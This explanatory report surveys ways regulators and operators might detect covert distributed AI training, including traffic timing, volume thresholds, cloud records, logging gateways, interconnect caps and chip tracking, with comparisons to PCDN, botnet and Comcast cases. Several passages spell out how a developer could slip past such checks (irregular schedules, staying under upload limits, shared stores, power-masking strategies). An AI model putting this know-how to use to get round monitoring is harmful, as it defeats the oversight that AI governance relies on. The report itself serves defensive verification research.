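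Requiring an alarm every day is a crude rule, since one missed day clears a real participant. Kimpson and colleagues combine evidence more flexibly in the power study. They compare the score of each five-minute reading with 5,000 readings from simulated data centers that ran mainly inference, and calculate $p$, roughly the share of those that scored at least as high. Each reading then contributes a factor

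$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The method multiplies the factors and raises an alarm once the product exceeds 1,000. If a reading ranks above all 5,000 comparisons, its factor is about 35, so two such readings are enough to raise an alarm. A typical reading with $p = 0.5$ has a factor of 0.71 and lowers the product. If the readings are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 0.1%, however long the observer watches. Over one simulated day, the method raised three false alarms in 2,000 inference-only runs, or 0.15%.

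An error rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for one data center, but on 100 million lines it again means up to 100,000 false alarms. To expect no more than one, the threshold would have to rise from 1,000 to 100 million. Only six readings that each multiplied the evidence by 35 would exceed that. But the guarantee depends on the readings being independent, and the researchers warn that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulation. For example, a regular backup that resembled training would keep adding evidence against an innocent customer until the total passed any threshold.

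Some innocent network lines show the same timing pattern as training every day, so repeating a timing test would not rule them out. An observer could rule out many of them by also checking whether the transfers stay the same size and whether traffic is equal in both directions.

### Comparing activity across sites

The connections between training sites are also evidence. In a ring, each site exchanges updates with two neighbors, and those neighbors should look suspicious too. An investigator who kept only flagged lines whose two main partners were also flagged would retain about 970 of the 1,000 real participants. If alarms on different lines were independent, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 100,000 to 0.1.

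Detection results for the two ends of a link between data centers aren't independent. Both ends carry the same bursts, so a detector that flags one will probably flag the other. Requiring two suspicious partners would rule out companies with only two data centers, but three centers that copied data to one another could still meet that requirement. A circle of 16 sites would be more unusual, if the observer could see enough of it.

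Sites that use a shared store don't contact each other, so an investigator would have to compare their timing. The roughly 100,000 flagged lines form about 5 billion pairs. If two unrelated lines both have a burst every 20 minutes, there is a 2% chance that their bursts start within 12 seconds of each other, which is one training step in the running example. About 100 million pairs would therefore match by coincidence, and watching longer wouldn't rule them out, because two lines with the same period stay aligned. Scheduled jobs would match even more often than chance predicts, since many start exactly on the hour.

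Irregular timing makes this comparison much stronger. If gaps vary randomly between 26 and 102 minutes, an unrelated line has only about a 0.5% chance of matching the next gap to within 12 seconds. After five gaps, which take a little over five hours on average, probably no false pairs would remain among the 5 billion. A developer who varies the schedule to defeat a search for fixed periods therefore makes the sites easier to link, as long as they still exchange updates at the same time.

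Lines can also match for reasons unrelated to training, such as downloading the same game update or following one backup service's irregular schedule, which weakens this evidence. Further matches would add little if they had the same cause. The investigator would still need to compare the volume and direction of the traffic.

The observer also has to see more than one site. A provider that serves a fraction $s$ of the sites can compare about $s^2$ of the pairs. If it serves a fifth of the sites, it would see on average about three of the 16 sites and five of the 120 pairs. It would have at most a 13% chance of serving at least one site and both its neighbors in the ring. If it serves one-twentieth of the sites, it would have a 19% chance of serving two or more.

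Providers could pool their records, but this would also produce more false matches. A search across 20 equally large providers would involve 400 times as many pairs as a search by one. If the gaps were irregular and the errors independent, requiring two more matching gaps would more than offset this increase. If many innocent lines followed a common schedule, pooling would add more of them to the list of suspects.

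## Past cases of operators identifying dispersed machines by their traffic

Network operators were searching their traffic for scattered machines long before low-communication training existed. Chinese carriers look for home lines that resell upload capacity, security teams look for the servers that control hacked computers, and the American cable company Comcast once singled out customers who shared files with BitTorrent. None of these searches targeted AI training, but they show which clues operators have relied on. Public accounts rarely include the number of innocent customers caught.

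### Home lines that resell upload capacity

A peer-to-peer content delivery network (PCDN) delivers videos and other files from ordinary users' connections instead of a company's own servers. *基于大数据赋能的PCDN业务识别技术研发* (项, 段 and colleagues, 2024) describes how this became a business in the Chinese province of Henan. As home upload speeds rose, some traders combined many home lines, attached routers and set-top boxes with PCDN functions, and earned rent by speeding up delivery for companies such as Douyin, Bilibili and JD.com. The team, who work for the carrier China Unicom in Henan, developed a system to identify these lines, mainly large bundles of them.

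A training site could use the same method. The 4-bit ring in the running example needs to upload 440 Mb/s, which a developer could spread over ten average American cable lines. Each line would then upload at close to its full speed day and night, much like a PCDN line.

*Jiangsu Communications Administration Orders ISPs Not to Arbitrarily Suspend or Throttle Broadband* (catcat.blog, 2024) reports that by April 2024, carriers in some provinces were suspending home connections or cutting their upload speeds. To get their service back, customers often had to arrange a home visit for photographs and sign a guarantee. The blogger complained of losing speed despite running only a server and home storage. The technology site besthub.dev reports many complaints about Shanghai Unicom, which mistook customers' file sharing for commercial PCDN and penalized them.

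Both sites report that the communications regulator in Jiangsu province told carriers to stop arbitrarily cutting off or slowing lines in the name of PCDN enforcement. The regulator reportedly said the practice had no legal basis and violated customers' contracts. The evidence is screenshots and reposts, so the order's exact wording and scope are uncertain.

Some customers may not know they are uploading. IT Services Circle's *How to Disable PCDN in QQ Music Desktop Client* explains that Tencent's music program can use a listener's computer as a PCDN node unless the listener turns off a playback setting. A carrier that finds heavy uploads on that listener's line has correctly detected PCDN traffic, but the customer isn't renting anything out.

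A dispute in Shaanxi province shows how hard a mistake can be to correct. 大风新闻's *游戏主播家里电信千兆宽带被限速,因“上载内容过多”* (2026), a report by a regional news service, describes the case of a professional video game streamer. He said China Telecom slowed his gigabit line without warning on 1 August 2026, when he had been streaming for a little over three hours a day. A technician inspected his equipment the same day and told him that a monitoring system had detected too much uploading, probably by mistake. The man signed a promise to use the line properly, but the company's head office refused to restore his speed despite several requests from local staff. He still had no usable connection on 14 August.

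The visit and the signed promise match the procedure in the 2024 complaints, although the report doesn't mention PCDN. Even a home inspection didn't resolve the dispute. A government searching for AI training would have the same difficulty if its inspectors and monitoring system disagreed, and wrongly cutting off a business could do far more damage than cutting off a household.

Chinese carriers don't appear to have published the thresholds they use. Lawtee Blog gives two, from what its author believed was a provincial carrier's user agreement, seen in a WeChat group. According to this unverified document, a line counts as PCDN if it uploads more than 10 GB in a day or contacts addresses outside the province 10,000 times in a month.

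The upload limit, if carriers really use it, is low enough to catch many ordinary customers. Three hours of live streaming at 8 Mb/s would upload 10.8 GB. The four home cameras in the earlier comparison would upload 86 GB a day, and a first backup could exceed the limit for several days in a row.

The contact limit works out to about 333 contacts a day. A site in a ring that opened one connection to each of its two neighbors every 20 minutes would make only 144 contacts a day, so it would stay below this limit while uploading 470 times as much as the upload limit allows.

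### Upload limits and download limits

The Russian provider Dom.ru limits downloads instead. CNews' *В России началось замедление домашнего интернета. Россияне слишком много качают* (2026) reports that the company began slowing home lines to 50 Mb/s after 3 TB of downloads in a month. The limit initially applied in Yekaterinburg, Samara and St Petersburg. Dom.ru estimated that it would affect 1% of customers and said that such heavy use came mainly from people using home lines commercially. Russia's antimonopoly service said it would assess whether the limit was justified.

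The table applies the two limits to the training traffic estimated earlier, as if each participant were on a home line, although most of the machines were probably in data centers.

| Participant | Uploads per day | Time to download 3 TB |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4-bit ring, running example | 4.7 TB | 15 hours |
| 146-fold compression, shared store | 140 GB | 1.4 days |
| INTELLECT-1 | 580 GB | 5 days |
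| Covenant-72B | 65–140 GB | 1–10 days |
| Node-0 | 59 GB | More than a month |
| INTELLECT-2 | Probably under 10 GB | 18 hours |

Neither limit would catch every participant. A Node-0 volunteer would exceed only the upload limit, and an INTELLECT-2 volunteer would probably exceed only the download limit. All the INTELLECT-2 volunteers together would have uploaded at most about 35 GB of text a day, so if four or more machines shared the work equally, each would have uploaded less than 10 GB.

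The limits would also catch far too many other people. In the earlier example of 1,000 participants among 100 million lines, if the limits flagged 1% of all lines, at most one flagged line in 1,000 would belong to a participant. Dom.ru can tolerate this because it wants to restrict heavy use whatever the cause, and it offers to restore the speed for a fee. An AI regulator would have to find out what each flagged line was being used for.

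A speed limit could still disrupt training that no one has identified. At 50 Mb/s, a volunteer in INTELLECT-2 would need about two hours and 45 minutes to download each new version of the weights. The run would complete nearly eight steps in that time, but the tests that found no harm from delays only went up to four steps.

Russia's largest provider, Rostelecom, told CNews that it may temporarily slow a line whose traffic is tens or hundreds of times the average while it runs checks. The company was responding to a report, which it denied, that it had cut a Novosibirsk customer's speed from 500 to 20 Mb/s after 4 TB of downloads. A threshold set as a multiple of the average would rise as household use grows.

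### Servers that control hacked machines

A botnet is a group of hacked computers that receive commands from a control server. Botnets are a closer comparison to covert training runs than PCDN lines are, because a botnet's owner wants to keep the server hidden.

The simplest method is to check traffic for addresses that someone else has already identified. In slides for RIPE 75, a meeting of network operators, Vaziri proposed loading flow records into an open-source search engine and comparing them with lists of control servers published by organizations such as Spamhaus and Team Cymru. Any customer who contacts a listed address may have an infected machine. This method works even when the traffic pattern is ordinary, but it can't find a server that isn't on a list.

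Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues built Disclosure, a system for finding unlisted servers that control hacked machines. According to the abstract in the *Full Program* of ACSAC, a computer security conference, it uses flow sizes, the way clients contact a server, and the timing of the traffic. Hacked machines often exchange short messages of similar sizes with their control server, contact it at regular intervals, and continue through the night. The researchers tested the system on two large real-world networks and found that it could process billions of flow records a day in real time.

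All three clues would also apply to a training run with a central server, because the replicas would send the server updates of equal size in every round, day and night. The evidence that operators can search for such patterns in full-scale flow records is therefore better in Disclosure than in the laboratory tests.

It is weaker evidence that they could do so without many false alarms. Disclosure also used reputation scores to reduce its false alarms. Outside organizations assign these scores to addresses and networks based on their history of abuse. A newly rented server that only collects model updates would have no such history, so investigators would need another independent source to narrow the list, such as records of who bought accelerators.

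Botnets are also often much larger than training runs. A control server with 10,000 infected machines has 10,000 clients that behave alike for a detector to find, while the server in the running example has only 16. An access provider that serves one in 20 of each server's clients would see about 500 members of the botnet but on average fewer than one training site.

### Comcast and BitTorrent

Comcast identified file sharing by its protocol, using deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of packets as well as their addresses. When it wanted to stop a connection, it sent forged reset packets, which signaled to each computer that the other had ended the connection.

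The public learned what Comcast was doing because file sharing stopped working. *FCC Finds Comcast's Network Management Practices Violate FCC Policy* (Ide, 2008) recounts that growing complaints in 2007 led the Associated Press to investigate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also investigated and concluded that Comcast was selectively targeting customers who uploaded files with BitTorrent and similar programs. A provider that watched for training traffic without interfering with it would give its customers no such sign, so outsiders would find it much harder to discover the monitoring or measure its mistakes.

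Comcast described its practice as a limited measure against congestion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, rejected this explanation. It found that the equipment also worked outside busy hours and in neighborhoods without congestion. A customer could use an extraordinary amount of capacity and be unaffected if they avoided the programs Comcast disfavored. FCC chairman Kevin Martin said the company had blocked uploads at all hours, regardless of file size, Dow Jones reported.

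The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) followed a complaint that Comcast had secretly degraded peer-to-peer applications. The order gave Comcast 30 days to disclose its methods and required a plan to stop the practice by the end of the year, according to WilmerHale's *FCC Issues Long-Awaited Comcast Order on Net Neutrality Violation* (2008). It imposed no fine, and Comcast said it had already set itself the same deadline. Comcast appealed in September 2008, according to the docket in Justia's *Comcast Corporation v. FCC*. In April 2010, the appeals court overturned the order because the FCC had not shown that it had the authority to issue it.

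Comcast's success is weak evidence on whether training can be recognized from traffic volume or timing, because the company used neither to choose its targets. BitTorrent was a public protocol used by millions of people, and an ordinary connection opened with a fixed message containing the protocol's name, so equipment could look for the same message everywhere. Two private training sites that connect over TLS would send no such message in readable form, and their owner could change the software at any time.

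### Which of these clues a training run would share

An open run would be the easiest to find, because operators could use the same method they use for listed botnet servers. If INTELLECT-2's relay addresses were public, an access provider could search its flow records for customers who had contacted them. Even coarsely sampled records would show a single 62 GB download. The provider could find participants even on business lines. The method works less well if participants connect through Tailscale or another service that many unrelated customers use.

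A run that exchanges updates through a commercial store hides its members from this kind of search, because a list containing Cloudflare's addresses, for example, would match almost every household. The total volume on a home line might still attract attention, as PCDN traffic does, but the carrier wouldn't know the cause. The storage company could search its access logs for clients that connect on a common schedule, as Cloudflare could have done with Covenant-72B. This resembles Disclosure's search for control servers, although automated backups and software distribution could produce similar patterns.

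The storage company would have less reason to look, however. Unicom's staff saw PCDN as an abuse of home service, and botnets attack operators' networks and customers. Developers who pay for the storage their training run uses are ordinary customers, so the company would probably search for them only if a law or a government request required it.

A private run that connects its sites directly over business lines would have very little in common with these cases. Investigators could not look for a published address or a readable protocol, and heavy uploading is normal on many business lines. They would have to rely on the size, balance and timing of the transfers. Disclosure used related clues, but it looked for many clients around one server and filtered the results with reputation scores. If the sites are connected in a ring, each contacts only two others, and their addresses may have no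 suspicious history.

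## Assessments of network monitoring as a way to verify AI rules

Policy researchers generally doubt that anyone could find covert training by watching public networks, but they are more hopeful about measuring traffic at data centers regulators already know about. The most direct assessment came in May 2026 from Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He rated six measures against a developer who evades AI rules by splitting a training run among many small sites. The last two columns of the table give the burden on everyone else and whether he recommends the measure.

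| Measure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters with large memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
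| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider could analyze only its volume and routing. Rahman argues that the volume can be small. In his simulations, a training run can exceed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act, with less than 40 Mb/s of traffic at each site. Developers can also adapt the traffic to show no regular pattern, without slowing the training. He writes that whether any detection method could work needs more research, but that the problem seems to favor evaders. Even if a regulator found one site, it might not be able to prove that the site belonged to a larger run.

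These ratings are Rahman's qualitative judgments, and he didn't test a detector on recorded traffic. The 40 Mb/s figure also comes from a mathematical model. Its main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, which he extrapolates to AI models 10 to 300 times larger.

### What 40 Mb/s looks like on a real line

Rahman compares 40 Mb/s with the average speed of an American household line, 310 Mb/s down and 57 Mb/s up. Total data use is a better comparison, because households leave their lines mostly idle. Over 30 days, a constant 40 Mb/s is about 13 TB, 18 times what the average American cable household uses. If half of that traffic were outgoing, the site would upload more than 100 times the household average.

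On a home line, the volume would therefore put the site among the heaviest users, even if the traffic had no regular pattern. It wouldn't show that the customer was training a model, because many other subscribers also use more than 5 TB a month. To stay below that level, a site would have to average less than about 15 Mb/s. Rahman's figures suggest this would be expensive. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs $31 million if each site has a 100 Mb/s line, $119 million at 30 Mb/s, and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. A developer who feared attention from home internet providers would have to pay much more or use another kind of line.

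Most developers would probably choose a business line anyway because of the power their hardware needs. Rahman limits each site to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which at about 700 watts each would draw 11 kW day and night, before cooling. On a business line, 13 TB a month is unremarkable. It is 4% of what a 1 Gb/s connection can carry, and the 100 business cameras in the earlier comparison upload ten times as much. Rahman's conclusion about volume holds here, but it doesn't settle whether the balance or timing of the transfers could reveal a site.

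The 40 Mb/s figure may also be too low for some ways of exchanging updates. Rahman's simulator assumes 150-fold compression based on Covenant-72B, where every participant downloaded the others' updates. His scenario with 100 Mb/s lines has 34 sites. If 40 Mb/s covers one update in each direction, each site would need about 1.3 Gb/s to download the other 33 sites' updates, which is more than many business lines can carry.

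A non-exhaustive search found no published replies to Rahman's paper. The clearest opposing argument predates his paper and concerns rented computers.

### Records that cloud companies already keep

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could recognize a training run that a customer has split into smaller jobs. Their proposed two-step method uses information that cloud companies already have, including who pays, which hardware each customer rents and for how long, how fast the servers exchange data, and how much data enters and leaves.

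1. The company compares each job with three thresholds, for total computation, computation per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any of them counts as potential training.
2. The company looks for potential training jobs that belong together, either because the same customer ran them one after another or because they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It adds up their computation. If the total crosses the legal limit, or if the jobs together are fast enough to train a leading model within three or four years, an inspector follows up.

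The second step works across companies only if they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist think this reporting is practical because they expect fewer than ten companies to be able to host training of the largest models.

They also argue that disguising a job can only add activity. A customer can generate fake traffic on top of the real work, but the computation that training needs remains. This argument is good for computation but weaker for traffic, because low-communication methods reduce the amount of data. Seferis and Fist reply that a thousandfold reduction would still leave a lot of data, which would flow at regular intervals. The experiments on irregular timing undermine the claim about regular intervals. With 146-fold compression, a site in the running example uploads about 7,300 times less data than in conventional training at 16 bits. To catch those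 uploads, the data threshold would have to be roughly 10,000 times lower than the volume of conventional training.

Such a low threshold would flag more innocent customers, but a cloud company has far fewer customers to check than an internet provider. Suppose 1,000 of its customers rent enough accelerators to be worth checking, and ten of them take part in a covert run. If a detector finds 99% of participants and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about half of the customers it flags would be participants. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run.

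The method is still theoretical, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it would fail if sites could train together while exchanging almost no data. They also expect each part of a split run to be large. Rahman's scenarios instead divide runs among dozens to thousands of small sites, which Seferis and Fist agree would make detection harder.

Kryś and colleagues refer readers to this proposal but are less confident about it, writing that work on identifying customers and monitoring their jobs isn't moving fast enough to address the risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of cloud records as possible today, but only within one company. It cites a classifier that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power use and network bandwidth. Such classifiers are less accurate when a run is spread over several providers, and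 nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to fool them.

Seferis and Fist contradict Rahman less than their paper's title suggests. Their method covers customers who rent accelerators from a cooperating company, while Rahman is mainly concerned with a developer who buys the hardware without telling anyone.

### Gateways that log everything leaving a data center

Cloud records show how much data a customer sends, but not what it contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would let an inspector check the contents too. It would sit on every connection between a data center and the outside world, usually just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption.

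The device calculates a hash of the data passing through it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change and can't be turned back into the original. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator must keep the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the AI computation and checks that it gives the same result. Optical splitters copy the light in the fiber so both sides can check the device's work without trusting each other's processors.

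If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the inspector checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would expose an operator who misreports 0.1% of records with 96% probability.

The gateway could work well against low-communication training, because a pseudo-gradient isn't a chatbot reply. Suppose each of the 117 accelerators at a site in the running example generated 2,000 tokens per second for customers, and each token was sent in its own 200-byte message. The replies would total 56 GB in 20 minutes, and a 1.9 GB training update would be about 3% of the outgoing data. If records were equal in size, 100 random checks would have a 95% chance of including part of an update. An internet provider watching the same connection for months might still not learn what the data were.

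Storage would be affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a data center with 100,000 accelerators would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

Nobody has yet tested the complete design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a single data center link typically carries 100 Gb/s. They do point to existing equipment that performs similar tasks at that speed. Repeating AI computations exactly is also still difficult. Inspectors would have to monitor the building to make sure no other connection bypassed the gateway. The researchers say their proposal does not cover undeclared computers.

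### Traffic limits that allow inference but not training

A simpler approach is to limit how much data groups of accelerators can exchange. In a MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such limits especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The external connection could carry text requests and replies but would be too slow for gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to the data center but not to the operator's code.

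In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version under Scher's supervision. They connected two servers, each with two graphics processors, and measured the traffic between them while running different kinds of work. They proposed a limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s).

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s on average |
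| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | Nothing, then spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Conventional training | 2–3 GB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its spikes were still far above the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour, which would catch slower transfers.

The limit would also rule out the 40 Mb/s of traffic that Rahman considers hard to notice on the public internet, since that is five times the limit. In the running example with 146-fold compression, downloading the other sites' updates would take eight hours at 1 MB/s instead of 23 seconds at 10 Gb/s. A round would last at least eight hours instead of 20 minutes, so training would run about 24 times slower.

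Low-communication training exceeds inference traffic by a smaller margin than conventional training does. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that conventional training needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 73-fold relative to 16-bit numbers, together cutting its uploads by a factor of about 2,200. By this rough measure, uploads from such a run would still be about 45 times inference traffic. Better compression could narrow the gap further, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know how little traffic a dangerous training run would need.

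Some legitimate work approaches or exceeds the limit. Image generation peaked at 70% of the limit with only one request every two seconds. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded it, so the rule would need an exception. Inspectors would have to keep that exception narrow, because the machines in the INTELLECT-2 training run also received a full set of weights with each new version of the model. The researchers caution that their limit might not stop reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference.

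By one estimate, an operator could install the monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks. But the operator would control the software and could easily falsify its reports, so a treaty would need more secure equipment. The test used only four processors and a basic version of DiLoCo.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification technology, proposes a much higher limit. Each data center would be divided into pods of 72 processors, with each pod's outside connection capped at 1 Gb/s. A router would send each incoming request to a random pod, which would make it hard for pods to cooperate on training. Each pod would have only enough memory to run today's largest models, so training a model ten times larger would require many pods to exchange data over the slow connections. The company estimates that training such a model would take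 at least 350 times as many processor-hours as normal.

The factor of 350 is uncertain because an AI research tool generated the analysis behind it, nobody has built or attacked the system, and one of the analysis's scenarios gives a factor of only 140. The estimate also depends on the cap, so a 10 Gb/s connection would reduce it to 35. Lucid Computing doesn't claim to prevent the training of models that fit inside one pod. The cap alone wouldn't stop the 4-bit ring in the running example, which averages 440 Mb/s per site. The operator would also have to move web searches and other tools out of the pods, which would disrupt research more than ordinary chatbot services.

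Traffic limits can't detect training that stays inside one group of machines, but a power meter might. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators trying to hide training from such a meter. The most effective of eight strategies hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the meter detected at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small training experiments, that strategy required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same model quality. A regulator could measure both traffic and power at a declared site, since a strategy that hides training from one measurement may not hide it from the other.

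### Finding sites that nobody declared

A gateway, a traffic limit and a power meter all require someone to install equipment at a known address, and a covert developer would not declare its sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared sites as a separate problem. Inspectors have to check what known data centers are doing and also establish that nobody is hiding data centers or large, dispersed collections of chips.

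Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

The verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe don't include monitoring by internet providers, but two of them use network evidence. Network taps cover known data centers, and intelligence work, which includes intercepting communications, could help find hidden ones. Baker and colleagues note that countries have long experience gathering intelligence and may be able to do it without the other side's cooperation, but that its effectiveness is unclear. Other countries would also find the results hard to verify.

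Their analysis covers thousands of AI chips used for several months. Rahman's scenario for 10²⁵ operations needs only 544 chips at 34 sites, although training takes up to two years. A plan designed for larger groups of chips might therefore miss a run that exceeds the EU's threshold.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory, count them on arrival and use cameras to check that they are not moved. Distributed training strengthens the case for this approach but also expands the task, since inspectors may have to monitor sites too small to matter on their own.

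Rahman likewise relies mainly on chip tracking and human sources. He proposes that developers register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, even if its computing power is below the limit. He estimates that a covert developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more. More sites would need more staff, any of whom might report the operation. The extra sites would also give internet providers more lines to notice, though Rahman doesn't count this as a benefit.

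One of these methods could give investigators the first address they need to search flow records. Rahman expects that tracing one site to the others from traffic alone would be difficult, but argues that physically inspecting a single site could expose the wider operation. The machines there need addresses to send their updates to, so inspectors could look for those addresses in the software. They would have to act quickly and at several sites at once, because newer training methods can continue after losing a site.
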